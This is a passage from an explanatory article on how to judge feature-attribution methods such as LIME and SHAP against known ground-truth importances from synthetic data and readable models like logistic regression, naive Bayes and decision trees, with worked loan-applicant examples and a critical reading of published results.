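# Ground-truth feature importance from simplified data and interpretable models

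## Why the true feature importance of a black box is unknown, and two ways around it

Feature attribution is a group of techniques in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A feature is one input to a model, such as an applicant's income, a word in a sentence, or a pixel. A feature-attribution method, or explainer, takes a trained model and one of its predictions and assigns each feature a number, its importance, for how much it contributed to that prediction. People mostly use explainers on black boxes, which are models, such as deep neural networks, whose predictions nobody can explain by looking at their structure.

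Explainers can be wrong, and there is no agreed way to tell when they are. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use metrics for judging explanations, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. One difficulty they name is the lack of a ground truth, meaning a set of correct importance scores to compare an explainer's scores with. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "ground truth" usually means the correct class labels.) Some researchers have responded by building artificial test cases in which they know the correct importance scores.

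Suppose a bank that screens loan applications with a neural network refuses an applicant, who wants to know why and what she would have to change. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses a case of this kind. One explainer might divide the refusal between her debts (0.35), her income (0.34) and her short credit history (0.31), while a second gives 0.50, 0.24 and 0.26 for the same refusal. Both put debt first, but they disagree about how far ahead it is and what comes second.

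The bank cannot look up which list is closer to the truth. It has every weight in the network and can run the network on any application, but none of the weights gives the contribution of income to this refusal. If one did, the network would not be a black box and the bank would not need an explainer. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) and *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) both start from this circularity.

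Both lists are local, meaning that they concern one applicant, while global importance is a single list for a whole dataset. Income may matter most across all the bank's applicants and still play almost no part in the refusal of a woman with an ordinary salary and enormous debts, so even a correct global list would be the wrong standard for her case.

### How explainers produce their scores

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many variants of an input by switching parts of it off, runs the black box on each, and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the importance scores. An interpretable model that imitates a black box in this way is called a surrogate. For images, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes switching off a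 patch as filling it with an average of its neighbours.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in that paper, estimates Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features and the winnings are the model's output. Let $v(S)$ be the output one would expect from the model when one knows only the features in the set $S$. With $M$ features in the full set $F$, feature $i$ receives

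$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

which is the average amount that feature $i$ adds, over all orders in which one could add the features. Two features are enough to see it work. Say the network's risk score is 0.10 when one knows nothing about the applicant, 0.30 with her debts alone, 0.20 with her income alone and 0.70 with both. Debt adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.35. Income adds 0.10 or 0.40, which averages to 0.25. The two values sum to 0.60, exactly the rise from 0.10 to 0.70.

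Gradient methods need access to the inside of the model. They take the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes with feature $i$. This can make an important feature look irrelevant where the output has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, gives the example $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.993, but the gradient at $x=1$ is only 0.034. Integrated Gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one and multiplying by the change in that feature. In the example, this gives 0.993, the whole difference.

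Permutation importance needs no derivative. It shuffles one column, so that each applicant gets someone else's income, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become, which gives a global score. A local version measures how much one applicant's prediction changes when her income is replaced with other applicants' incomes.

These procedures can give different results even when each is carried out correctly, because they define importance differently. In the example with four risk scores, removing debt from the complete application lowers the risk by 0.50 and removing income lowers it by 0.40, while their Shapley values were 0.35 and 0.25. Debt and income together raise the risk by 0.30 more than the sum of their separate effects. Removal attributes the full 0.30 to each feature, while the Shapley value splits it equally between them. Even someone who knew the function perfectly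 would therefore have to choose a definition of importance before any value could be called the true one.

The choice of baseline, the reference input used to measure a feature's contribution, also matters. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which Integrated Gradients, applied to the same model and input, could give most features different signs with a zero baseline than with an average one. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six explainers on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

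Treating exact Shapley values as the true feature importance would not settle the argument. A test built on them would only measure how well an explainer approximates SHAP's definition, so it would not help anyone who doubts that definition. With 30 features, the formula also needs $2^{30}$ values of $v$, about a billion, for every applicant.

### Why deletion tests do not supply the answer

One way to evaluate an explainer without knowing the true feature importance is to experiment on the model. Researchers remove the features that the explainer ranks highest, and if the output barely changes, the ranking was presumably bad. For tabular data, Akhavan Rahnama writes the score as $|f(x')-f(x)|/|x-x'|$, where $x'$ is the input after the removal. For images, researchers usually delete pixels in order of importance and plot the output as it falls (the deletion curve), or start from an empty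 image and add the pixels back (the insertion curve), then compute the area under each curve. These curves are still in common use. For example, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores explainers by the insertion area minus the deletion area, using two kinds of perturbation because the results are sensitive to such settings.

But most models cannot accept a missing value, so removing a value means replacing it with another one, often zero or the dataset average. Suppose the refused applicant is 22 with three years of credit history, and the dataset average is 16 years. Replacing her three years with the average describes a person who began borrowing at the age of six. The training data contains nobody like that, so the network's output for her could be anything. And if her income happens to equal the average, replacing it changes nothing, however much the model uses income.

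Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can get. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, then replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant. Accuracy dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information a classifier needs. Lost information therefore cannot by itself explain the drop to 0.5%, and the original network was failing because it had not been trained on images of this kind.

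They then built a small artificial case, with 16 features and a yes-or-no label:

$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10}+\mathbf{d}\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10},\qquad y=(z>0).$$

The hidden number $z$ determines the label, and only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only the first four of the sixteen features carry information about the label. The term $\mathbf{d}\eta$ adds noise from a single shared source to all sixteen. Hooker and colleagues removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. The accuracy of a least-squares model still fell quickly, so that ranking would have scored well on a deletion test.

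Their remedy, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), trains a new model after each round of removal. It works as intended on the artificial data, where accuracy holds steady until the uninformative 75% of features are gone and informative ones start to be removed. But the bank wants an explanation of the network that refused the loan, and ROAR examines a different network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a drop in accuracy is still informative. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) identifies another problem, a persistent bias related to how blurry the attribution maps are.

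The choice of replacement value is a separate problem, even for a simple model. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion score on a ResNet-50, and the ranking changed with the replacement value. They then proved that the same thing happens for a linear model $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+b$. If deletion sets a feature to zero, the best-scoring methods include Integrated Gradients and the gradient times the input. If deletion adds uniform noise, the plain gradient scores best. Setting $x_i$ to zero subtracts $w_i x_i$ from the output, whereas adding noise to $x_i$ changes the output by an amount that depends on $w_i$ but not on $x_i$, so the two tests favor different rankings of the same model's features.

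Insertion gives steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of its score accumulates on images far outside the training distribution. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that even black images can produce high confidence. Akhavan Rahnama points out that there is also no threshold for how large a change in output should count as proof that a feature mattered. A deletion test measures how a model responds to a particular kind of damage. Inferring a feature's importance in the undamaged input from that response requires an extra assumption, which is often a poor one on real data.

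### The blame problem

Akhavan Rahnama uses the term "blame problem" for cases where an explanation scores badly and nobody can tell whether the explainer or the black box is at fault. In one of his examples, LIME marks a bird's body as the important part of a photograph, the tester deletes the body, and the network still predicts a bird. LIME may have been wrong, or it may have been right about the original photograph while the network is unreliable on a photograph with a hole in it.

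Anyone who judges an explanation by eye faces the same doubt. Suppose an explainer ranks postcode as the most important feature in the refused applicant's case. Either the explainer is wrong, or the bank's network did rely most on her postcode, which it should not have done. A sensible-looking list can also mislead, because the network may use the postcode while a faulty explainer reports debt. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the four combinations of a sound or faulty model with a sound or faulty explainer, and visual plausibility leads a person to the correct conclusion in only one of them.

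A loan officer's list of good reasons for refusing a loan would not show which features a black box uses. In its online catalogue of evaluation metrics, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) classes agreement with human annotations as a measure of plausibility, not of true feature importance, because a black box may have learned a spurious shortcut or a valid reason that the annotators did not think of.

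### Simple data or a simple model

To know the true importances, a researcher has to give something up, and the two obvious choices are the real data and the real model.

In the first approach, the researcher simplifies the data and keeps the black box. She generates random incomes, debts and shoe sizes, marks an applicant as a defaulter whenever debt exceeds half of income, and trains a neural network on this data. The rule doesn't use shoe size, so an explainer that gives it a high score appears to be wrong. How to divide the credit between debt and income is less clear. According to DFKI's catalogue, some researchers only list the relevant features, while others compute gradients or Shapley values from the generating formula.

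In the second approach, she keeps the bank's real records but uses a simple model. She trains a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability, and runs LIME or SHAP on it as though it were a black box. Those explainers only submit inputs and collect outputs, so they run exactly as they would on a neural network. But she can read each feature's contribution from the weights and compare it with the explainer's output. The models DFKI lists for this purpose include linear regressions, decision trees and small neural networks with weights set by hand.

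Synthetic data lack the complex correlations of real data, and they don't solve the blame problem, because the network may have learned a rule other than the intended one. Akhavan Rahnama considers the problem solved for interpretable models, since the importance scores come from the model being explained. An explainer that gets a weighted sum wrong deserves little trust on a deep network, but a weighted sum is an easy test, so an explainer that gets it right may still fail on a deep network.

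### What the truth is true of

The two approaches use different kinds of ground truth. Data-based ground truth comes from the process that generated the data, regardless of what the model learned, while model-based ground truth comes from the model, whether or not it learned the right relationship.

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment in which the data-based truth and the model-based truth differ. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. Those 40 genes are the data-based truth. They then trained a Lasso, a linear regression that pushes many weights to zero. When several genes rise and fall together, a Lasso tends to keep a few and drop the rest, so the genes with nonzero weight, which are the model-based truth, may not be the same 40. An explainer can match one list or the other,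 and researchers disagree about which it should match. Chen and colleagues think it depends on whether the user is a loan applicant or a biologist.

The artificial data of Hooker and colleagues have the same ambiguity. Their "worst possible" ranking is the worst with respect to the data, but the least-squares model will generally give some weight to the twelve uninformative features too, because they contain the shared noise $\eta$ and subtracting them helps to cancel it out of the other four. Deleting them therefore damages the model. So part of the deletion test's apparent failure was a correct result about the model, judged against the importance of the features in the data.

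Even with simple data, the ground truth can be based on the model rather than the data. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) generate artificial inputs from separable parts, remove one part cleanly, and take the change in the trained model's output as the truth.

Four questions are therefore worth asking about any test with known importances: whether the researchers simplified the data or the model, whether their ground truth is true of the data or of the model, how they checked it, and how far the test is from the settings in which people use explainers. The last two concern verifiability and realism, which often conflict.

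Checks vary greatly in strength. Reading a weight from a regression is about the strongest. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses a weaker one. It places circles, squares and triangles on busy cartoon backgrounds, treats the shape's pixels as the ground truth, and infers from a test accuracy of around 99% that the networks use the shape. DFKI's catalogue describes this inference, from accurate predictions to the intended reasons, as the central assumption of tests that take their ground truth from the dataset. The assumption can fail. For example, if every applicant's tax bill is a fixed share of her salary, a network that uses only the tax bill is exactly as accurate as one that uses only the salary.

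### Measuring the distance from the truth

Suppose a researcher has got this far and knows that the true importances of debt, income and credit history are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. She can now mark the two explanations of the refused loan. Call the first one A and the second one B. She still has to decide what "close to the truth" means, and three measures are common. For an explanation $\phi$ and a truth $\lambda$ over $M$ features:

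- Euclidean distance, $\sqrt{\sum_j(\phi_j-\lambda_j)^2}$, is the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. Zero is perfect.
- Cosine similarity, $\sum_j\phi_j\lambda_j\,/\,(\lVert\phi\rVert\,\lVert\lambda\rVert)$, is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows. One is perfect.
- Spearman rank correlation compares only the order. With no ties it equals $1-6\sum_j d_j^2/(M(M^2-1))$, where $d_j$ is the difference between the ranks of feature $j$ in the two lists. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

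| | Debt | Income | Credit history | Spearman | Euclidean | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | | | |
| A | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.085 | 0.99 |

A has a perfect rank correlation and B a mediocre one, but B is clearly better by distance and cosine similarity. Both results are reasonable. A ranks the applicant's three problems correctly but would leave her thinking they are about equally serious. B gives her debts exactly the right weight and swaps the order of the other two problems, which are close in importance.

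Distance and cosine can also conflict. An explanation of (1.00, 0.60, 0.40) doubles every true score. Its cosine and rank correlation are a perfect 1, but its Euclidean distance of 0.62 is far worse than that of A or B. This matters because not all explainers use the same scale.

Akhavan Rahnama leans towards rank correlation for tables because users usually see features sorted by importance, and thinks cosine may suit text and images better, but he regards the choice as an open question. Under rank correlation, swapping two neighbouring features lowers the score by the same amount anywhere in the order, so an explainer that swaps features with true importances of 0.002 and 0.001 loses as much as one that swaps features with 0.50 and 0.30. This is awkward when a table has many columns, because with forty irrelevant ones, most of the score can come from the order of numbers that are practically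 zero.

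## Explaining models that can be read directly: linear regression, naive Bayes and decision trees

Researchers can test explainers on an interpretable model even if it is badly trained, because a good explainer should report the model's weights, including any that are wrong.

### Recovering the words a model uses

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) included a test of this kind in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They trained classifiers to separate positive from negative reviews, using 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews and holding back 400 from each set for testing. Two of the classifiers were readable: a sparse logistic regression, in which most words have a weight of zero, and a decision tree, which sorts a review by a series of yes-or-no questions about its words. They trained both to use at most ten words for any one review, and those words served as the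 ground truth. Each explainer then listed ten words per review and was scored on recall, the share of the true words on its list.

LIME's average recall was above 90% for both models on both sets of reviews. A rival method, parzen, fitted a smooth approximation to the whole classifier and took its gradient, and its recall was low. Another method greedily removed words one at a time until the prediction changed. Its recall was about the same as parzen's on the logistic regression and much lower on the decision tree, because removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's prediction.

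Recall above 90% is good, since ten words picked at random from a review with a hundred different words would recover a tenth of the true ones on average. But the test is lenient. If the model used four words, LIME could list those four and six irrelevant ones in any order and still score 100%. High recall shows that LIME finds the right words, but not that it correctly measures how much each one counted, which is what the refused loan applicant needs to know about her problems.

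### Reading contributions from the formula

A stricter test needs a true number for every feature. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2024), in *Can Local Explanation Techniques Explain Linear Additive Models?*, take theirs from additive models, whose output is a sum of terms with one feature in each. (The first author is the Akhavan Rahnama of the blame problem.) They call each term a model-intrinsic additive score, and for a linear regression one can see it at a glance:

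$$f(x)=w_0+\sum_{j=1}^{M}w_jx_j,\qquad \lambda_j=w_jx_j.$$

If the weight on debt is 2 and the applicant's debt is 1.5, debt contributes 3.

Logistic regression computes the same kind of sum as linear regression, $s=w_0+\sum_j w_jx_j$, and converts it into a probability $P=1/(1+e^{-s})$. The odds are $P/(1-P)=e^{s}$, so their logarithm is $s$, and feature $j$ contributes $w_jx_j$ to the log-odds. The probability itself is not a sum of one-feature terms, since a given change in debt moves it a lot near 50% and hardly at all near 99%.

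Gaussian naive Bayes works differently. For each class $c$ it learns a bell curve for each feature, with mean $\mu_{jc}$ and spread $\sigma_{jc}$, and it treats the features as independent within a class. Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{P(c)\prod_j \mathcal N(x_j\mid\mu_{jc},\sigma_{jc})}{P(x)}.$$

Dividing by the same expression for the other class, $\neg c$, cancels $P(x)$, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

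$$\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(\neg c\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(c)}{P(\neg c)}+\sum_j\underbrace{\log\frac{\mathcal N(x_j\mid\mu_{jc},\sigma_{jc})}{\mathcal N(x_j\mid\mu_{j\neg c},\sigma_{j\neg c})}}_{\lambda_j}.$$

Each $\lambda_j$ measures how much more likely the feature's value is in one class than in the other. Suppose debt, on some scale, averages 1 among people who default and −1 among people who repay, with a variance of 1 in both groups. A debt of 1.5 then scores $-(0.5)^2/2+(2.5)^2/2=3$ in favour of default. A debt of 0 is equally likely in both groups, so it scores 0.

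LIME and SHAP normally explain probabilities. For a fair comparison, Rahnama and colleagues give them the log-odds function instead, which both software packages allow.

### Forty datasets

The experiment uses 40 public tables. Rahnama and colleagues fitted linear regressions to the 20 tables where the task is to predict a number, and both logistic regression and naive Bayes to the 20 where the task is to predict a class. They rescaled numeric columns to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. They one-hot encoded categorical columns, replacing a column such as housing with a separate 0-or-1 column for each possible value.

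Rahnama and colleagues ran three explainers on each model: LIME, KernelSHAP (the version of SHAP that works on any model) and Local Permutation Importance (LPI), which swaps in values from other rows. LIME and KernelSHAP drew 5,000 samples for each explanation. The score is the Spearman correlation between the absolute values of the explainer's importances and the true ones, averaged over the test rows. They expect a mean above 0.7 and treat 0.5 as the minimum. Rahnama's blog post about the work, *evaluating local explanations with mias*, uses 0.7 as the pass mark.

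LIME and SHAP perform well on linear regression, averaging 0.885 and 0.920 over the 20 datasets, and neither falls below 0.7 on any of them. LPI averages 0.677 and is erratic, scoring 0.997 on two datasets and −0.105 on another.

The results are different for the classifiers. On logistic regression LIME averages 0.258, SHAP 0.212 and LPI 0.237, and on naive Bayes they average 0.137, 0.228 and 0.115. For the Audit dataset, the best of the three explainers reaches 0.075 on logistic regression and 0.061 on naive Bayes. Rahnama and colleagues interpret this as a failure to rank the features correctly for even 10% of the test rows, but a mean correlation doesn't measure the share of rows ranked correctly. A mean of 0.075 could come from mediocre rankings on every row, or from very good rankings on some rows offset by very bad ones on others. On the Adult dataset, LIME's scores span the full possible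 range. Rahnama and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust these explainers for high-stakes classification, and that the explainers need a way to return no explanation.

It is odd that LIME and SHAP pass one test and fail the other. An explainer uses only a model's inputs and outputs, and the outputs of linear regression and of logistic regression on the log-odds scale both have the form $w_0+\sum_j w_jx_j$.

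Rahnama and colleagues suggest that LIME and SHAP perform poorly because they fit linear surrogates to predicted probabilities, or because classifiers have more complex decision boundaries. Neither reason applies to logistic regression here, because the explainers were explaining a function that is linear in every feature, not the probabilities. Rahnama and colleagues also attribute the results on a few datasets to inaccurate models. But ground truth taken from a model describes that model correctly even if its predictions are inaccurate, and the logistic regressions for Attrition, Donor, Loan and Thera had a test accuracy of 1.00 and still produced failing scores. The remaining possible causes are the data and the ground truth itself.

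### Three correct answers for one prediction

Rahnama and colleagues use the formula $f(x)=2x_0-x_1$ as an example. We will explain its output at $x=(1,3)$ in a dataset where $x_0$ averages 1 and $x_1$ averages 0.

| Method | $x_0$ | $x_1$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, $w_j$ | 2 | −1 | How fast does the output change with this feature? |
| Additive score, $w_jx_j$ | 2 | −3 | How does this input differ from one made of zeros? |
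| Shapley value, $w_j(x_j-\bar x_j)$ | 0 | −3 | How does this input differ from the average one? |

All three rows are correct, but anyone who takes one as the truth will mark the other two as wrong. The model's output is −1 at this point and 0 when all the inputs are zero, and the additive scores add up to the difference, −1. The average output is 2, so the Shapley values add up to −1 − 2 = −3. The Shapley value of $x_0$ is zero because its value here is average, even though it has the largest weight in the model.

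The Shapley formula in the last row holds for every additive model if one treats the features as independent. Such a model has the form $f(x)=c+\sum_j g_j(x_j)$. Learning the value of feature $i$ replaces the average of $g_i$, written $\overline{g_i}$, with $g_i(x_i)$ and doesn't change the other terms. The expected prediction therefore changes by $g_i(x_i)-\overline{g_i}$, whichever features one already knows. The Shapley value averages this change over all orders of learning the features, so it is also $g_i(x_i)-\overline{g_i}$. For a linear term, this equals $w_i(x_i-\bar x_i)$.

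OpenXAI, a 2022 benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues that also includes synthetic Gaussian data, uses the first row, taking the bare weights of a logistic regression as the true importances. According to Rahnama and colleagues, this is visible in OpenXAI's code but not in its paper. They object that the weights are a global explanation, identical for every row of data. The weights do ignore the applicant's own values, but the weights of a linear function are also its gradient at every point, so they correctly answer the local question about rates of change.

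The choice of ground truth predictably affects which methods score best. In OpenXAI's tests, gradient methods such as SmoothGrad came closer to the ground truth than LIME and SHAP. The gradient of a logistic regression's probability is $P(1-P)\,w$, which points in the same direction as $w$ for every input. A gradient method therefore matches this ground truth almost by construction, while SHAP scores lower because it takes the applicant's values into account.

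LIME and SHAP do not necessarily belong in the same row either. In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues distinguish methods that fit a simple model in the neighbourhood of an input from additive feature-attribution methods. A surrogate fitted to raw feature values returns slopes, which should be compared with the weights of the model being explained, whereas one fitted to features that are switched on and off returns contributions.

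The additive score may not be the right way to measure contributions, because it depends on choices that have no effect on any prediction. In an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) respond to the objection that infinitely many sums could add up to the same prediction. They answer that theirs is the only decomposition the model uses to produce the log-odds. This describes the arithmetic correctly, but the arithmetic itself depends on those choices.

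Suppose the bank's model includes age, with a weight of −0.02 per year on the log-odds of default. The applicant is 22, so her age contributes −0.44. If the bank stores year of birth instead, and the current year is 2026, the weight becomes +0.02, the intercept falls by 40.52, and every prediction stays the same. But her year of birth, 2004, contributes +40.08, which makes it by far the most important feature in her application. The Shapley value doesn't change. If the average applicant is 40, and so was born in 1986, it is $-0.02\times(22-40)=0.36$ in the first version and $0.02\times(2004-1986)=0.36$ in the second.

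*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* points out that even a model made only of additive terms has no unique additive explanation when its terms are correlated. For example, if two columns always hold the same number, $x_1+x_2$ and $2x_1$ give the same predictions on all the data, so whether $x_2$ matters depends on which formula the model uses. Reading the formula still shows what that particular model computes, but the importances it gives are not necessarily true beyond that model.

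### Categorical columns and the missing baseline

Standardising a numeric column gives it an average of zero, so $w_jx_j$ equals $w_j(x_j-\bar x_j)$ and a correct SHAP value matches the additive score. One-hot columns do not average zero. For example, if half of all applicants rent, the column for renting averages 0.5.

Suppose the bank's logistic regression has one numeric feature, debt, and three housing columns. The applicant rents, and her debt contributes 0.3 to her log-odds of default.

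| | Debt | Rents | Owns | Lodges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| Share of applicants | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Her value | | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive score | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.36 | −0.16 |

The additive score assigns zero to her not owning a home, because the home-ownership column contains a zero. The Shapley value counts it as the largest factor against her, because 30% of applicants own a home and are much safer borrowers. The rank correlation between the absolute values in the last two rows is −0.11, so even a SHAP implementation that computed Shapley values exactly would score worse than chance on this applicant.

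The additive scores of one-hot columns have a problem similar to the one with the year of birth. If we add 1 to all three housing weights and subtract 1 from the intercept, no prediction changes, because every applicant has exactly one kind of housing. But the score for renting rises from 0.4 to 1.4. The Shapley values of the individual columns also change, but their sum stays at 0.40.

The failures cluster in datasets with categorical features, as they should if this is what went wrong. The averages below come from sorting the published scores for the 20 classification datasets.

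| Model | Datasets | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 with numeric features only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 14 with some categorical features | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Naive Bayes | 6 with numeric features only | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Naive Bayes | 14 with some categorical features | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.13 |

In the 14 datasets with any categorical features, no explainer reaches 0.5 on either model. Rahnama and colleagues report that scores decline as the number of categorical features rises. In a more controlled experiment, they started with 40 synthetic numeric features and turned progressively more of them into categories. Scores fell for all three explainers, even on linear regression, where LIME and SHAP had passed. This fits the idea that the type of column matters more than the type of model.

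The baseline explanation is still an inference, and there is evidence that it is incomplete. The number of categorical features seems to matter less than whether there are any. Explanations score very poorly on Audit, where only 3 of 26 features are categorical, and somewhat better for logistic regression on HR, where 10 of 12 are. Audit's three features could still become a great many one-hot columns, but a second result is harder to reconcile with the baseline explanation. Rahnama and colleagues repeated the study with min-max scaling, which rescales numeric columns to the range from 0 to 1, so their averages are no longer zero. If a mismatched baseline explained everything, SHAP's scores should have dropped. On logistic regression, LIME fell from 0.258 to 0.165 and LPI from 0.237 to 0.067, but SHAP rose slightly, from 0.212 to 0.239.

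The 2021 preprint strengthens the suspicion that the software causes part of the failure. It covers the same 20 classification datasets and three explainers as the journal article, but its scores are much higher. For Audit with logistic regression, Rahnama and colleagues report 0.515 for LIME, 0.511 for SHAP and 0.703 for LPI in the preprint, compared with 0.075, −0.004 and 0.029 in the journal article. On the six datasets with only numeric features, however, LPI's scores are identical in the two versions to three decimal places, while they differ on almost all the others. The treatment of categorical columns presumably changed between the versions, although both describe one-hot encoding in nearly the same words.

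The study's own formulas also provide a check on its results. LPI averages $f(\hat x)-f(x)$ over replacements for one feature. On an additive model, this average equals $\overline{g_j}-g_j(x_j)$, which is the Shapley value with the opposite sign. The study ignores signs, so SHAP and LPI should have produced identical rankings in every dataset if they used the same reference rows. But on the red wine data with linear regression, SHAP scores 0.881 and LPI scores 0.143. Slightly different reference rows might reorder a few features of similar importance, but a gap this large suggests that at least one of the programs computes something other than the printed formula. It might, for example, average absolute changes instead of signed ones.

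These problems don't clear LIME or SHAP, but they mean that the poor headline results combine real errors by the explainers, a disagreement about baselines and possibly a software problem. Nobody can separate these causes using the published averages. The most trustworthy results are from the datasets with only numeric features, where LIME does well on logistic regression, with scores from 0.695 to 0.918. SHAP scores only 0.461 on Haberman and 0.223 on Spambase, which is strange because its exact answer on a linear function of standardised features should match the truth. Naive Bayes is less informative even on these datasets, because its additive scores are zero where the two classes are equally likely, and the average applicant may not be at that point.

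LIME and SHAP pass on linear regression when scored by rank correlation, but their average cosine similarities are only 0.05 and 0.075, and LPI's is −0.342. Two lists of positive numbers cannot have a negative cosine, so this calculation must have kept the signs. LIME and SHAP therefore put the features in roughly the right order of size, but do hardly better than chance when direction is included. Because the rank test ignores direction, an explainer could pass it while telling the applicant that her high income was the reason for her refusal, when it had actually counted in her favour.

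In the example that Rahnama and colleagues use to show that similarity measures can disagree, the measures actually agree. The true importance scores are (0.32, 0.20, 0.42), and the two candidate explanations are (0.21, 0.10, 0.32) and (0.21, 0.30, 0.12). All three measures favour the first explanation, since the Euclidean distances are 0.18 and 0.33, the cosine similarities are 0.99 and 0.82, and the rank correlations are 1 and −1. The paper says that rank correlation favours the first but that Euclidean and cosine similarity favour the second. It seems to have treated a distance as a similarity, and the cosines it prints also favour the first. The general claim still holds, because the measures did disagree about the two explanations of the refused loan.

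### Using readable models to test deletion metrics

Researchers can also use a model with known contributions to check measures of explanation quality, such as deletion scores. If deletion scores measure how accurate an explanation is, they should rank explainers in the same order as the known contributions do. Rahnama and colleagues compared the two and found that the explanations with the best deletion scores were often not the most accurate.

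The Breast Cancer dataset is a useful example because all 30 of its features are numeric. For logistic regression on this dataset, all three explainers come close to the true feature importances, with rank correlations of 0.882 for LIME, 0.871 for SHAP and 0.803 for LPI. The deletion test here measures the area under a curve of changes in probability, so higher scores are better. LPI scores 73, LIME 24 and SHAP 14. The least accurate explainer, LPI, therefore scores far above the other two, and LIME scores well above SHAP although their accuracy is almost equal.

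This may be partly because deletion sums signed effects, so opposite effects cancel. If one feature contributes +3 to the log-odds and another −3, removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, and an explainer that correctly ranked them first and second gets no credit. The probability scale distorts the score further, because large changes in log-odds barely change the probability when the model is almost certain.

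In *A Comprehensive Study on Fidelity Metrics for XAI* (2024), Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover tested fidelity metrics, which people use to grade LIME and SHAP. They trained decision trees on synthetic images and used the metrics to score explanations taken directly from the trees. These explanations should have received perfect scores, but none of the metrics gave one, and the best was off by about 30%. They concluded that the metrics were not reliable enough for real use.

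A small tree shows how this can happen. Its first split refuses any applicant whose debts exceed half her income, and its second refuses any remaining applicant with less than four years of credit history. The applicant has large debts and three years of history. The first split refuses her before her history is used, so an explanation read off her path attributes the refusal entirely to debt. A deletion test replaces her debts with the average. She then passes the first split, but the second refuses her because of her short history. The output is the same, so the test scores debt as unimportant. The same weakness made greedy word removal do badly on trees in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues.

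However, the path may not be the ground truth. If the applicant wants to know what to change, "debt" is a misleading answer, because paying off her loans would not get her accepted. The Shapley value relative to an average applicant, whom the tree accepts, splits the refusal equally between debt and credit history, since either one is enough to cause it. For debt and credit history respectively, the path gives (1, 0), single deletions give (0, 0) and Shapley gives (0.5, 0.5). So a metric that gives the path explanation a low score may be faulty, or it may measure a different kind of importance in the same tree.

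## Explaining additive models that contain interactions

The small tree had no single correct explanation because debt and credit history acted together in it. The same problem appears in a formula as simple as

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2x_3.$$

A yearly bill made up of a fixed fee plus a debt multiplied by an interest rate is an additive model with an interaction. The fee contributes its own amount, but nobody can say how much of the interest comes from the debt and how much from the rate, because there would be no interest if either were zero.

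Take the input $(1,2,3)$, where the output is 7, and suppose the three features vary independently with averages of 0, 1 and 1.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_2$ and $x_3$ together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Setting one feature to zero | 1 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley value, average baseline | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

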